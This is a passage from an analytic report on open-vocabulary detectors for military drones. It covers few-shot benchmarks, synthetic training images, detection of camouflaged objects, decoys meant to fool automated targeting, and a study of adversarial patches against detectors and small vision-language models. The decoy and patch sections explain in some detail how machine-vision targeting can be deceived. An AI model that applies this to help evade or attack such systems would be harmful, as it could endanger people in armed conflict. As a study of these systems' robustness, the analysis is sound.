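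For the few-shot test, each model received pictures with ten labelled examples of every class. The team tested the models on each dataset separately, without adjusting any settings to suit it. The table shows the average precision of Grounding DINO when given only class names and after fine-tuning on the examples, next to that of LW-DETR, the best detector trained on the full data. The last column divides Grounding DINO's gain from the examples by the gap between its name-only score and LW-DETR's score.

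| Image domain | Names only | Ten examples | Full training | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 21.8 | 31.8 | 55.2 | 30% |
| Documents | 7.9 | 29.6 | 59.1 | 42% |
| Plants and animals | 28.2 | 40.8 | 57.0 | 44% |
| Industrial | 10.3 | 37.5 | 68.5 | 47% |
| Medical | 2.1 | 17.9 | 52.5 | 31% |
| Sports | 13.0 | 33.1 | 56.5 | 46% |
| Other | 18.1 | 32.6 | 59.9 | 35% |
| All | 15.7 | 33.3 | 59.4 | 40% |

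Ten examples per class closed about 40 percent of the overall gap to the fully trained detector. They helped least on aerial and medical images, where more than two thirds of the gap remained. The aerial result is the most relevant to drones, although the aerial datasets show objects such as sheep, pylons and floating waste, not armoured vehicles. These figures are approximate because the fully trained detector has a different design from Grounding DINO, which might have scored higher or lower if fully trained.

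Pretraining contributed a good deal to the few-shot result. YOLOv8 detectors, which had no training on text, scored only 20 to 23 after the same ten examples. More labels could make up for the lack of text training. A small YOLOv8 trained on a tenth of each training set, on average no more than about 160 pictures, scored 41.3, well above Grounding DINO with ten examples per class.

Using pictures only as prompts did not narrow the gap. MQ-GLIP, a detector that accepts names and example pictures, scored 12.0 with names, 6.2 with pictures and 12.0 with both. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 with names and 9.2 with pictures. These examples came from other images in the dataset, whereas SAM 3 was given a box in the same image, which helps explain why SAM 3 gained so much more. RS-MPOD also gained from examples in other images, but it had already been trained on aerial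 images.

Given only an object's name, SAM 3 did no better than the older models, even though its training data covered 4 million distinct phrases. Carion and colleagues measured 15.2 for SAM 3 on the same benchmark, against 15.7 for a small Grounding DINO. After fine-tuning on ten examples per class, SAM 3 reached 36.5 and the small Grounding DINO 33.7. Carion and colleagues list aircraft types and thermal imagery, both common in military work, among the things that SAM 3 handles poorly without further training.

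### What the contest winners added

Robicheaux and colleagues ran a contest on 20 of the datasets, which closed in June 2025 with entries from 25 teams. The baseline, a fine-tuned Grounding DINO, scored 33.3. The winning team, BEATON, scored 50.1, and the next two scored 49.6 and 48.5. On aerial images, BEATON scored 51.3 and the baseline scored 39.8.

The organisers gave no fully trained score for these 20 datasets. If it were 59.4, as it is for all 100, BEATON would have closed almost four fifths of the gap between the name-only score of 17.1 and full training. Using 59.4 here is a guess, but the result suggests that the 40 percent in the main benchmark understates what a skilled team can achieve with ten examples.

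Much of the improvement came from work that an army would also have to do. BEATON started from an unpublished detector that it had pretrained on five million selected web images and another million examples labelled with help from a vision-language model. The second team, FDUROILab, used a publicly available Grounding DINO of the same broad design as the baseline. It distorted and combined the few training pictures for more variety, and used a vision-language model to correct wrong names. It also ran training 50 times for each dataset, or 1,000 times in total.

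The third team, NJUST-KMG, searched for the best settings for each dataset by measuring accuracy on validation pictures. These are also labelled, so a ten-example method that uses them needs more than ten examples. A force with only ten pictures of a new vehicle would have to hold some back from training or accept settings chosen for other objects.

The contest recipes required less labelling but more engineering and computing. Once an engineer has written such a recipe into software, other people can use it for new types of vehicle. They would depend less on engineers if the same recipe kept working, but would need them again whenever a new kind of picture required different settings.

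### Generated pictures of 15 military vehicles

If ten pictures are too few, software can generate more. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, tried this at TNO with 15 vehicle types, including the Leopard and T-90 tanks, the BTR-80 troop carrier and two military trucks. They collected 959 real photographs from the web and used either 8 or 24 of each type for training, another 10 of each for validation, and the remaining 449 for testing.

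The team started from FLUX, a public model that generates pictures from text by removing noise from a random image step by step. It can draw a generic armoured vehicle but not the details of particular types. For each type, the team trained a separate adapter on the 8 or 24 real photographs, captioned by a vision-language model. GPT-4 then wrote new scene descriptions, from which each adapted model generated 150 pictures.

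Grounding DINO, prompted with "military vehicle", found the vehicle in each picture, so nobody had to draw boxes by hand. The type label came from the adapter that had made the picture. The open-vocabulary model thus removed part of the labelling even though it was not the detector in use. Carion and colleagues similarly sped up labelling by having software check SAM 3's outlines and people correct only the failures, which cut the average time per pair of picture and phrase from 90 to 23 seconds. Most of the saving came from pictures without the named object. For pictures that contained it, the time fell only from 236 to 152 seconds.

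Finally, the team fine-tuned a detector, RF-DETR, on different mixtures of pictures. It repeated each training run three times and measured AP at the 0.5 overlap threshold on real photographs. It also tested pictures rendered from 3D models of the vehicles and a version of FLUX guided by outlines from those models.

| Training pictures | 8 real per type | 24 real per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
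| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and generated from outlines | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real and 3D renderings | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, generated from outlines, and 3D renderings | 82.7 | 89.3 |

The generated pictures added 8 points when there were 8 real photographs per type, and 2.8 points when there were 24. Going from 8 to 24 real photographs added 20.2 points, about two and a half times as much as adding 150 generated pictures to the first 8. The generated pictures can only recombine what FLUX has learned from the web and from the same few photographs.

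Rendered pictures helped more than generated ones, but someone has to build a 3D model of each vehicle first. When trained on 8 photographs per type combined with renderings and outline-guided pictures, the detector scored 82.7, practically the same as with 24 photographs alone. So a force that already had a 3D model could train with 16 fewer photographs per type, which might save days of waiting when a vehicle has just appeared. It would still need more than 8, because the team also used 10 validation photographs of each type to choose the best version of the detector.

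The method shortens data collection, but the detector still has to be fine-tuned, and a new adapter has to be trained for each vehicle type first. The test used more real photographs than all the training did.

The photographs mostly show vehicles close up, so the vehicles were easy to find and the difficulty was in naming them. Generated pictures also tended to show vehicles from the front or slightly from the side, whatever viewpoint the prompt specified, and the outlines corrected this. A drone would need to recognize vehicles from above at long range, which the study did not test. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite another study in which inserting generated vehicles into real drone pictures improved detection by supplying more examples of the rarer types.

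### Which pictures the model gets

When a model learns from only a few examples, the choice of examples matters a great deal. Robicheaux and colleagues tested this with Detic, an open-vocabulary detector, on street photographs from self-driving research. Detic scored 14.4 with no examples and 16.6 after fine-tuning on five randomly chosen examples per class. An earlier study had drawn three random sets and kept, for each class, the one with the best accuracy on validation pictures. This selection raised the score to 18.3, above the 17.2 from ten random examples.

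Choosing the examples well therefore increased the gain from five examples by almost four fifths, but it required repeated training and labelled validation pictures. Robicheaux and colleagues tried a less demanding rule that picks the set with the largest objects, on the theory that large, unobstructed examples are the most useful for training. It scored 16.9, slightly better than chance, and did worse than chance on the rarest classes. They used this rule to pick the ten examples in Roboflow100-VL. The first drone pictures of a new vehicle are likely to be small, blurred or partly hidden, so the benchmark's few-shot scores may overstate how well a model would learn from them.

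Results vary even with the same pictures. The team trained YOLOv8 ten times on each dataset, changing only the random starting point and image distortions. On a single dataset, the standard deviation was about 2.3 points for an average score of 21 to 23, so a two-point improvement on one set of vehicles could be luck. Averaging over all 100 datasets reduced the standard deviation to 0.2 to 0.3 points, but a unit adding one vehicle would not have that many datasets.

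An opponent who decides what is visible early on could influence the examples without tampering with anyone's data. This is an inference from how the methods work. If a new truck first appears only with one kind of cover, the first ten pictures will all show that cover. Their labels will be correct, but the model may associate the truck with the cover and miss it once the cover comes off. In a class average, one unusual picture has a tenth of the weight among ten pictures, but only a thousandth among a thousand. The opponent's influence is therefore greatest in the first days, when few-shot methods are most useful.

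Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. If a team holds back some of the early pictures for testing, those show the same cover, and the model passes. Someone looking through ten pictures could notice that the trucks all look alike, and newer footage would make a better test when it arrives. Generated pictures might also help, since a caption can specify a vehicle without its cover. But an image generator tuned on the same ten photographs has no examples of what is underneath. Fokkinga and colleagues also did not test vehicles whose appearance had changed.

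## Finding camouflaged objects from a text description

Camouflage makes an object resemble its surroundings, which poses a different problem for an open-vocabulary model than a missing category does. A new vehicle with an unfamiliar name may still stand out clearly from the field behind it, so a better phrase or an example picture may be enough to find it. When a net in the colours of a hedge covers an ordinary truck, the model has learned the word "truck", but little in the picture matches it.

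A camouflage net can lower a truck's similarity to the word "truck" to about that of a nearby hedge, so any threshold low enough to report the truck also reports some of the hedge. A phrase such as "truck under a leafy net" may not help, because the hedge is leafy too. The detector must also find the boundary between the truck and the hedge, which the net hides.

### OVCamo and its 61 unseen categories

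*Open-Vocabulary Camouflaged Object Segmentation* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem as a research task. The model receives a picture and a list of category names, and must name the hidden object and segment it, which means marking its exact pixels instead of drawing a box around it.

Their dataset, OVCamo, has 11,483 images in 75 categories. Models train on 7,713 images from 14 categories and are tested on 3,770 images from the other 61. The images come from five earlier collections. One shows people in camouflage clothing, another shows plants, and the rest show mostly animals. The team merged or removed overlapping labels, such as "mantis" and "orchid mantis", so the test doesn't require distinctions as fine as telling a T-72 from a T-90.

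The table shows how six open-vocabulary segmentation models performed, first as downloaded and then after fine-tuning on the 14 training categories. The score, class IoU, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on both how accurately a model outlines an object and whether it names the object correctly.

| Model | As downloaded | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SAN | 0.319 | 0.204 |
| CAT-Seg | 0.310 | 0.088 |
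| ODISE | 0.302 | 0.189 |
| FC-CLIP | 0.285 | 0.072 |
| OVSeg | 0.273 | 0.123 |
| SimSeg | 0.094 | 0.066 |

Fine-tuning on camouflaged pictures made all the models worse. Pang and colleagues suggest that it damaged what the models had learned from a larger collection of ordinary photographs. A model can therefore lose some of its open vocabulary when it is trained further on hidden objects, as happened when TNO tuned CLIP on 12 vehicle types.

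Their own model, OVCoser, avoids this by leaving CLIP's weights unchanged and training only about 7 million weights around it. It first turns each category name into a vector, using phrases such as "a photo of the owl camouflaged in the background". A decoder then compares these vectors with the image features and draws a rough outline. During training, the decoder also predicts the scene's edges and depth, which helps it find boundaries that colour doesn't reveal. The model feeds the rough outline back in for a second pass, averages CLIP's features inside the final outline, and picks the closest category name. OVCoser scored 0.443.

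Pang and colleagues also measured how much of the remaining error came from the outlines. Supplying the true outlines raised the score to 0.701, so better outlines could add about 0.26, but wrong names would still lower it by about 0.30. With only the category name as a prompt, CLIP named 53.8 percent of the objects correctly from the whole picture and 67.1 percent when it used the true outline. Better phrases raised this to 70.4 percent, a gain about a quarter as large as the one from the outline.

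### Chaining CLIP with an outlining model

The COCUS system, which Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open-Vocabulary Camouflaged Object Segmentation with Cascaded Vision Language Models*, uses CLIP both before and after it outlines the object. Its version of CLIP accepts a mask along with the picture, so it can focus on one area while still using the rest of it.

In the first pass, the mask covers the whole picture. CLIP compares the picture with every category name and selects the best match. The software passes the vectors for that name and the picture to SAM, Meta's object-outlining model, as a hint about what to outline. SAM draws an outline, and an added component sharpens its edges. CLIP then processes the picture again with the outline as its mask and selects the final name.

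The first guess is right for about 75 percent of the test pictures, so SAM starts with the wrong word in about one picture in four. COCUS still does well, scoring 0.568 on the 61 unseen categories. Zhao and colleagues compare this only with fine-tuned rivals, including SAN, which scores 0.204 after fine-tuning. It is fairer to compare COCUS with SAN as downloaded, which scores 0.319.

Most of the gain came from training the outlining model. COCUS scored 0.545 with the mask-accepting CLIP as downloaded, and tuning CLIP on the 14 training categories added 0.023. Training the outlining model took only about 24 hours on two consumer graphics cards, but it relied on thousands of pictures in which people had already traced the hidden object.

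Some methods don't use those tracings. *Beyond Single Images* (2025) lists three, which scored between 0.64 and 0.79 for how closely their outlines matched the true shapes on COD10K, a standard camouflage test. COCUS's outlining model scored 0.905 on the same test. *ViCo-SAM3* (2026) describes a system that adjusts the text vectors to suit each picture, and reports that it had the best results in a comparison on OVCamo. That system was also trained on camouflaged pictures, with 30 passes over them.

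### SDDF and phrases that don't fit the background

A drone is more likely to run a detector than a chain of large segmentation models. *SDDF* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a camouflage detector built on the fast YOLO design and a benchmark called OVCOD-D, which has 6,469 training and 3,957 test images in 87 categories. Models train on 40 of the categories, and the other 47 are new to them. This benchmark is mostly animals too. The paper calls the categories species and includes scientific names in the prompts, and its main addition to earlier collections was 83 pictures of fire ant nests.

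SDDF replaces the single category name with at least 20 short descriptions. A vision-language model describes each picture in three sentences, covering the background, the object's physical features and how the two relate. The software collects the words used most often to describe each species and combines them into phrases. Many of these overlap, so it applies singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in which a set of vectors differs, and keeps at most ten.

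The next step addresses camouflage directly. For each region of the picture, the software gives every description t a weight:

w = cos(v, t) − cos(v̄, t)

Here v is the region's vector and v̄ is the average vector over the picture. A description that fits the whole scene as well as it fits the region gets a weight near zero. For a lizard on a rock, "grey and rough" might score 0.30 for the lizard and 0.29 for the picture average, giving a weight of 0.01. "Long thin tail" might score 0.25 and 0.13, giving a weight of 0.12. The software converts the weights into shares that add up to 1. With only these two descriptions, "long thin tail" would get 53 percent and "grey and rough" 47 percent, so the correction is mild.

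Finally, SDDF finds the spot that best matches the combined description and strengthens the image features around it by up to a factor of two. Features that match the text well and lie close to the spot are strengthened most. During training, another rule penalises boxes that extend into the background, though it made little difference in the team's tests.

The largest version of SDDF scored 56.4 on AP@0.5:0.95, compared with 53.4 for DOSOD (the best rival), 45.7 for YOLO-World of the same size, and 34.8 for a small Grounding DINO. All of these models had been fine-tuned on the 40 training categories and used the longer descriptions, so SDDF's new design accounts for its lead of about three points over DOSOD.

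Liang and colleagues tested an unmodified YOLO-World on the categories that OVCOD-D shares with LVIS, the test of everyday photographs, and report that it scored substantially lower on the camouflaged pictures. Their main results include no unmodified model, so it is unclear how much of the 56.4 came from training on camouflage. The smallest SDDF scored 64.2 on mildly camouflaged objects and 39.0 on severely camouflaged ones, although the severity measure also rates small objects as harder.

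### Whether the training carries over to new categories

The methods for both datasets had to be trained on camouflaged pictures, so neither set of methods avoids retraining. The training would still be worthwhile if a force had to do it only once and could afterwards find any hidden object by name.

Results on OVCamo partly support this. OVCoser and COCUS were trained on 14 categories and beat every off-the-shelf model on 61 others. But those 61 categories were "unseen" only in the camouflage training. CLIP's own training data probably included ordinary captioned photographs of most of the animals, whereas it probably wouldn't include photographs of a new vehicle.

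SDDF's headline score is weaker evidence because it combines the 40 training categories with the 47 new ones, and Liang and colleagues don't report the two groups separately. The new categories would have averaged about 53 if the training categories averaged 60, but only about 41 if the training categories averaged 75. In addition, 21 of the 47 new categories also occur in the detector's earlier training data.

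The results of training on all 87 categories offer indirect support. The largest SDDF model's score rose only from 56.4 to 59.4, and the smallest model's score hardly changed. Either the skill carries over well, or the new categories had too few pictures for the models to learn much from them. The second explanation is plausible because a few common categories supply much of the dataset.

The description of each species is based on pictures of it. The training set has no pictures of the new species, so their descriptions were apparently based on test pictures. To write a description of a hidden vehicle, a drone unit would likewise need some pictures of it, or someone who could describe it equally well.

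Every picture in both datasets also has something hidden in it, and Liang and colleagues left out pictures from their sources that had no camouflage. So, like the aerial test with short word lists, the datasets don't measure false alarms over empty ground. Animals mostly hide through their own colour and texture, whereas an army covers its vehicles with nets and branches. Neither test shows whether training on camouflaged animals helps a detector find camouflaged military equipment.

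### Camouflaged military vehicles

A TNO study by Stein, Eker and colleagues, *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), tested a detector on real military camouflage. They fine-tuned a version of Grounding DINO on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types. They then tested it on 303 web photographs of seven of these types under camouflage, including the Leopard 2, T-90 and M1A2 tanks.

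The team made camouflaged training pictures by typing a description of the camouflage into a public image-editing model, which added branches, nets or patterned covers to the existing photographs. As in TNO's earlier work with generated pictures, an unmodified Grounding DINO drew the boxes, and people then corrected them. The team made 1,080 edited pictures and got the best results when these made up a quarter of the training mix. As a control, it covered vehicles with plain black bars, much like those in TNO's earlier tests of CLIP.

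The table gives AP@0.5:0.95. Multi-spectral camouflage is meant to work against several kinds of sensor.

| Added to the real photographs | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Edits by FLUX.2 | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Edits by Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
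| Edits by Qwen, tuned on camouflage | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

Camouflage lowered the detector's score by 29.8 points, and Qwen's edits recovered 13.1 of them without hurting performance on uncamouflaged vehicles. Black bars alone recovered 5.8 points, so almost half of the benefit came just from training on partly hidden vehicles.

The edits didn't help with multi-spectral camouflage, probably because the editing models, like the recognition model, had seen few examples of it. Stein and colleagues then tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of pictures, making each pair by taking a photograph of a camouflaged vehicle and having Qwen remove the camouflage. When edited pictures made up half of the training mix, the multi-spectral score reached 79.8, but the score for all camouflage fell to 64.9.

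The detector also failed differently in this test than on the animal datasets, where the objects are hard to find but comparatively easy to tell apart. The photographs here were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles remained clearly visible. The detector could find them but couldn't tell which type they were, because six of the seven types have similar hulls, turrets and tracks and the camouflage hid the details that distinguish them. None of these tests covered a vehicle under a net seen from a drone at long range, which would be hard both to find and to identify.

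The method replaces the collection of camouflaged training pictures with a typed description, but it still requires retraining. Checking the boxes in 1,080 pictures would take three hours at an assumed ten seconds each, and the team also had to try out prompts and judge the results by eye. Removing the faulty edits, about a tenth of the pictures, made no meaningful difference, so a force could skip that step. Testing still required 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles, and for some types the team found no multi-spectral examples.

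### Image generators for hiding and for finding

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Text-guided Controllable Diffusion for Realistic Camouflage Images Generation* that camouflage research has too few pictures. They built a generator that places an object of a given shape in a scene where it blends in. *To Blend In, First Decouple* (2026) reports that a camouflage detector trained on pictures from its own generator did better on three tests with real pictures than the same detector trained on pictures from earlier generators.

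Those trying to hide objects can use the same technology. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) edits pictures of vehicles so that the vehicles blend into their surroundings and escape detection.

Generated pictures help the searching side at once, because detectors train on pictures. The hiding side has to turn a picture into a physical cover that works from many angles and in changing light, and fit it to each vehicle. But it can choose one cover and test it against real detectors before using it, while the searching side has to guess which covers to generate. Stein and colleagues' results suggest that this guess matters. Edits that resembled the real camouflage raised the foliage score by 20 points, while edits that didn't resemble it did not improve the multi-spectral score.

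## Decoys that fit the description

Decoys are fake weapons made of foam, plywood or air-filled bags. Unlike camouflage, which hides real targets, they are meant to make a detector report worthless objects. CSIS found that both armies in Ukraine often use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, which confuse recognition software and human operators.

### Replicas, mannequins and unarmed drones

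Metinvest, a Ukrainian steel company, announced in August 2023 that it had delivered 250 replicas of guns and radars to the armed forces, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*. Mykola Oleshchuk, who then commanded Ukraine's air force, said that Russian missiles had hit dummy Patriot air defence systems and dummy aircraft. Russian claims make this believable. Officials in Moscow said by May 2025 that they had destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and they claimed up to five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October, according to Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*. Some of the extra systems Russia claimed could have been decoys, but Russia could also have exaggerated.

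Russia has turned to Chinese suppliers for inflatable decoys. TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*, summarising an investigation by The Daily Telegraph, describes copies of Russian aircraft, tanks and missile launchers. Some of the aircraft reportedly cost only several hundred dollars. One manufacturer, Gauss, advertises models that imitate the heat of a running vehicle or its radar signature. Nobody outside Russia knows how many the army has bought. The Telegraph found $121.8 million of imports under the relevant customs code, but that code also covers camping and sports equipment.

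In November 2026, pictures appeared of a cheaper kind of decoy. Russian troops had parked pickup trucks beside roads in occupied Ukraine, with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns, to imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. According to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*, the displays probably target drones with machine vision, such as the Hornet, but there are no reliable data on whether they work.

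The clearest figures on decoys are for drones. Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed drones into its attacks, including the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which sends radar waves back towards their source, so the drone's echo resembles that of an armed Shahed. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, an essay for War on the Rocks, Maurin (2026) cites media reports that decoys make up half of the swarms. He puts their price at under $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine's defences include the Sting, an interceptor drone that costs $2,500, which can be less than the price of the decoy it destroys.

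None of these accounts shows that software, rather than a person, mistook a decoy for the real thing. The flying decoys mainly deceive radar, which does not use text prompts.

### Writing on how to deceive an automated chain

Édouard Maurin served at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and later founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He argues that hiding no longer protects troops who have to move under constant observation, and that they should stage false activity alongside the real movement. In his view, this activity should target both the enemy commander and the whole automated chain that senses, classifies and decides.

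Maurin's own evidence concerns people. In January 2025 he pretended by radio to be calling for help from a trench that Russian troops might have taken. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed three figures coming out to check it. He says he is proposing the effect on automated classifiers and has not observed it.

He expects a new decoy to work best when a classifier first encounters it, because a model trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it. This would resemble the retraining cycle for painted trucks, but with a harder first step. Stripes on a truck are obvious, while establishing that a tank is fake may take a closer look or a wasted strike. Factory-made replicas should be easier to learn than hand-built ones, since copies of one product look alike and the manufacturer publishes pictures of them. Even a decoy that fails may first use up an analyst's attention or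 some computing time.

Maurin was replying to Turner Shaw, who argued in Small Wars Journal (2026) that small units should learn to manage what the enemy's sensors pick up, because hiding better isn't enough. The US Army's leadership has moved in a similar direction. An October 2026 guide, *How The Army Fights*, asks units to be adept at camouflage and deception, according to Military Times' *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026).

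Colonel Timothy Price, who commands the Army's 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany, gave a more concrete version at a conference in Washington that month. The Vanguard USA's *Army 2nd Cavalry plans drone decoys to fool enemy sensors* reports that he wants ground robots with radio emitters to suggest a breakthrough in one place while the unit prepares it in another. Cheap drones would also provoke the enemy into switching on radars, which would reveal the radars' positions. These are still concepts and have no programme or named product. Such a robot needs to imitate a unit's radio emissions but may not have to look like a unit, so a better image model would not protect against it.

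### What a phrase can separate

A good dummy tank fits the word "tank" about as well as a real one does. Mannequins posed as soldiers match their description even more closely, because their pickup truck, uniforms and helmets can all be real. "Soldier in a helmet beside a machine gun" describes such a scene well, except that the soldier is a mannequin.

Breadth makes the decoy problem worse, because the tolerance that helps an open-vocabulary model recognise a repainted tank also lets it mistake a decoy with slightly wrong wheels for a tank. Its training probably adds to the problem, since captions on the internet tend to name what an object represents. A museum piece, a plastic kit and a tank in a video game may all be captioned "tank", and training on such captions does little to teach a model to separate weapons from likenesses.

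One remedy is to add a second phrase, "inflatable tank", and have the software drop objects that fit it better than the original phrase. This works only if the model associates the new phrase with decoys, which is uncertain because "inflatable tank" also fits a collapsible water container or a pool toy. The two phrases also share a word, so their vectors probably lie close together and real tanks will score fairly high on both.

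Suppose a real tank scores 0.31 for "tank" and 0.28 for "inflatable tank", while a decoy seen from nearby scores 0.29 and 0.32. The software keeps the tank and drops the decoy. From further away the decoy's seams disappear, its scores drift to 0.30 and 0.28, and it passes as real. (These numbers are invented.)

Simple geometry shows how soon that happens. The width that one pixel covers at the object is

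g = 2d × tan(θ/2) / N

where d is the distance, θ the camera's angle of view and N the number of pixels across the picture. CSIS gives 1 kilometre as the average range at which Ukrainian recognition software works in combat. A camera zoomed in to 10 degrees, with 1,920 pixels across, covers about 9 centimetres per pixel at that range. A hull 7 metres long spans 77 pixels, enough to recognise a tank, but a seam 2 centimetres wide has vanished. It would fill a single pixel only at about 220 metres. If the software shrinks the picture to 640 pixels, as the detectors in the STORE test did, the hull spans just 26. Many small attack drones also still send analogue video, which has poor resolution.

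A drone can get a better picture by flying closer, but it has to interrupt its search to inspect what may be an inflatable decoy.

Showing the model photographs of the decoy avoids the ambiguity of a written description. Resolution is still a limit, because catalogue photographs don't help much with a seam that the drone's camera can't resolve.

### How many reports are real

A hypothetical area contains 20 real vehicles and 30 decoys. The model detects 80 percent of the real vehicles (16) and 70 percent of the decoys (21). Of its 37 detections, 16 are real vehicles, so its precision is 43 percent.

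A second prompt then rejects half of the reported decoys (10.5 on average) and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the reported real vehicles (1.6 on average). That leaves an average of 14.4 real vehicles and 10.5 decoys, and precision rises to about 58 percent.

The same result in terms of odds makes it easier to see what drives it:

odds that a report is real = (real vehicles / decoys) × (share of real reported / share of decoys reported)

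For the first prompt, the odds that a detected object is real are (20/30) × (0.8/0.7) = 0.76, a probability of 43 percent. The probability before detection was 40 percent, since 20 of the 50 objects were real, so a detection gives almost no information about whether an object is genuine. The second prompt multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8.

An opponent who can buy more decoys can undo that improvement by also multiplying their number by 1.8. Going from 30 to 54 decoys brings precision back to 43 percent. At an assumed $500 each, the 24 extra decoys cost $12,000, about the reported price of two Hornets. Transport and setup would add to this, but it would still be a cheap way to offset a modest improvement in wording.

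Assuming that the phrase rejects half of the decoys is also optimistic if the seams are invisible. A second prompt that rejected 30 percent of all detections, real or fake, would leave 11.2 real vehicles and 14.7 decoys. Precision would stay at 43 percent, and nearly five real vehicles would be rejected.

### Experiments with real vehicles and replicas

These rates are invented because no public experiment appears to have measured them. Such an experiment would show pictures of real armoured vehicles and replicas of the same types to a vision model, or to a large vision-language model that answers questions about a picture, and count how often the model confused them.

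Two TNO studies come closest, but neither included both real military vehicles and copies of them. Stein and colleagues used no replicas, and the small trial with a standard decoy used no military vehicles. Stein and colleagues' detector had trouble with similar vehicles under camouflage, which is still discouraging because a tank and a good copy also differ in details.

CSIS is more optimistic, saying that recognition software picks up distinctions human observers miss and can identify decoys. It offers no test results, and it also lists decoys among the most pressing problems for the same software. Both claims could be true if the software identifies crude or familiar decoys but fails on new ones.

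An army that owns tanks and inflatable copies could run a useful experiment in peacetime by filming both from a drone at several distances, in ordinary and thermal video, and running public models on the footage. The most informative result would be the distance at which the second phrase stops helping. The army would have good reasons to keep that distance secret.

### Heat, movement, radar and context

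The usual reply is that nobody should judge a decoy from one picture. A real vehicle has a warm engine, leaves tracks, moves now and then and has people and supplies around it. According to CSIS, a thermal camera on the X10D, a drone made by the American company Skydio, lets an operator see whether a vehicle was recently active. A plain inflatable has no engine, so a thermal image can expose it even when its shape matches the text description given to the model.

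A cold object may also be a real tank that has been parked since yesterday. Suppose a heat check rejects 90 percent of the reported decoys and half of the reported real vehicles. Suppose also that half of the decoys are later fitted with heaters that fool it completely. All figures in the table are invented.

| Method | Real vehicles reported | Decoys reported | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt alone | 16 | 21 | 43% |
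| With the second prompt | 14.4 | 10.5 | 58% |
| With the heat check, unheated decoys | 8 | 2.1 | 79% |
| With the heat check, half the decoys heated | 8 | 11.6 | 41% |

A heat check distinguishes real vehicles from unheated decoys far better than text descriptions do, but it also rejects half of the real vehicles. If half of the decoys are heated, the check is worse than having no check, because it rejects a larger share of real vehicles than of decoys. Chinese suppliers already advertise heated decoys, though their heat may not look realistic on a thermal camera.

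Deceivers can imitate the other signs too. TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* reports that a US Army brigade training in Germany in early 2025 combined inflatable decoys with false radio signals to draw artillery fire. Price's robots would also move. But each imitation costs money, and all of them must be consistent with one another. A decoy tank that is warm but never moves, leaves no tracks and never receives fuel becomes less convincing the longer someone watches it.

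This approach reduces the need to retrain the image model, since a new replica that also lacks a heat signature fails the same check. But the force needs thermal cameras on more drones, longer flights, people who listen to radio traffic, and analysts who can put these together. CSIS reports that Ukraine is automating part of that work by combining drone video, satellite images, sound and text. The software that combines them also needs maintenance when the enemy changes its habits.

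Text prompts could still save some of the analysts' time. If checking one report takes ten minutes of circling and looking, the 37 reports in the example take about six hours. The second prompt leaves about 25 reports, which take a little over four hours.

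## Adversarial patches tested on eleven models

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an opponent computes to make a particular model fail. Unlike a decoy, it does not have to look like a real object, and to a person it may look like coloured noise on a shirt. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, sort the possible effects by whether the model misses an object, detects one that isn't there or gives an object the wrong label. Troops trying to avoid a drone would mostly want the model to miss them.

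*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) measured how well adversarial patches hide a person from eleven models. Three were closed-set detectors (YOLO11s, YOLO26s and RT-DETRv2) and three were open-vocabulary detectors (YOLO-World and two sizes of Grounding DINO). The other five were small vision-language models, which take a written request and output the coordinates of a bounding box. With 1.3 to 3.1 billion weights, they are small enough to run on some processors in vehicles and robots.

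### A grey square as the control

The team computed a separate patch for each model and placed it over the middle of a person's body, leaving the head and limbs visible. The main test used 331 photographs, each showing exactly one person. A model succeeded if one of its boxes had an overlap ratio of at least 0.5 with the labelled box.

Any square on someone's chest can cause a miss simply because it covers part of the person. The team therefore also ran each model on the same photographs with a plain grey square in the same place, and counted only those in which the model still found the person. They call the result the conditional attack success rate, or cASR:

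cASR = (photographs in G where the model fails with the patch) / (photographs in G)

G is the set of photographs in which the model finds the person despite the grey square.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 photographs, each showing one person. The grey square makes it miss 10 people, and the patch makes it miss the same 10 and 45 others. The raw failure rate of 55 percent is too high, because it includes misses that any square would cause. Subtracting the grey square's 10 gives 45 percent, which is too low, because the total still includes 10 photographs where the patch could not add a miss. The conditional rate excludes those 10 photographs and is 45/90, or 50 percent.

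The table gives the measured rates in percent. The last three columns split the failures by what the model did instead of finding the person.

| Model | Type | cASR | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Closed-set | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| YOLO26s | Closed-set | 65.3 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
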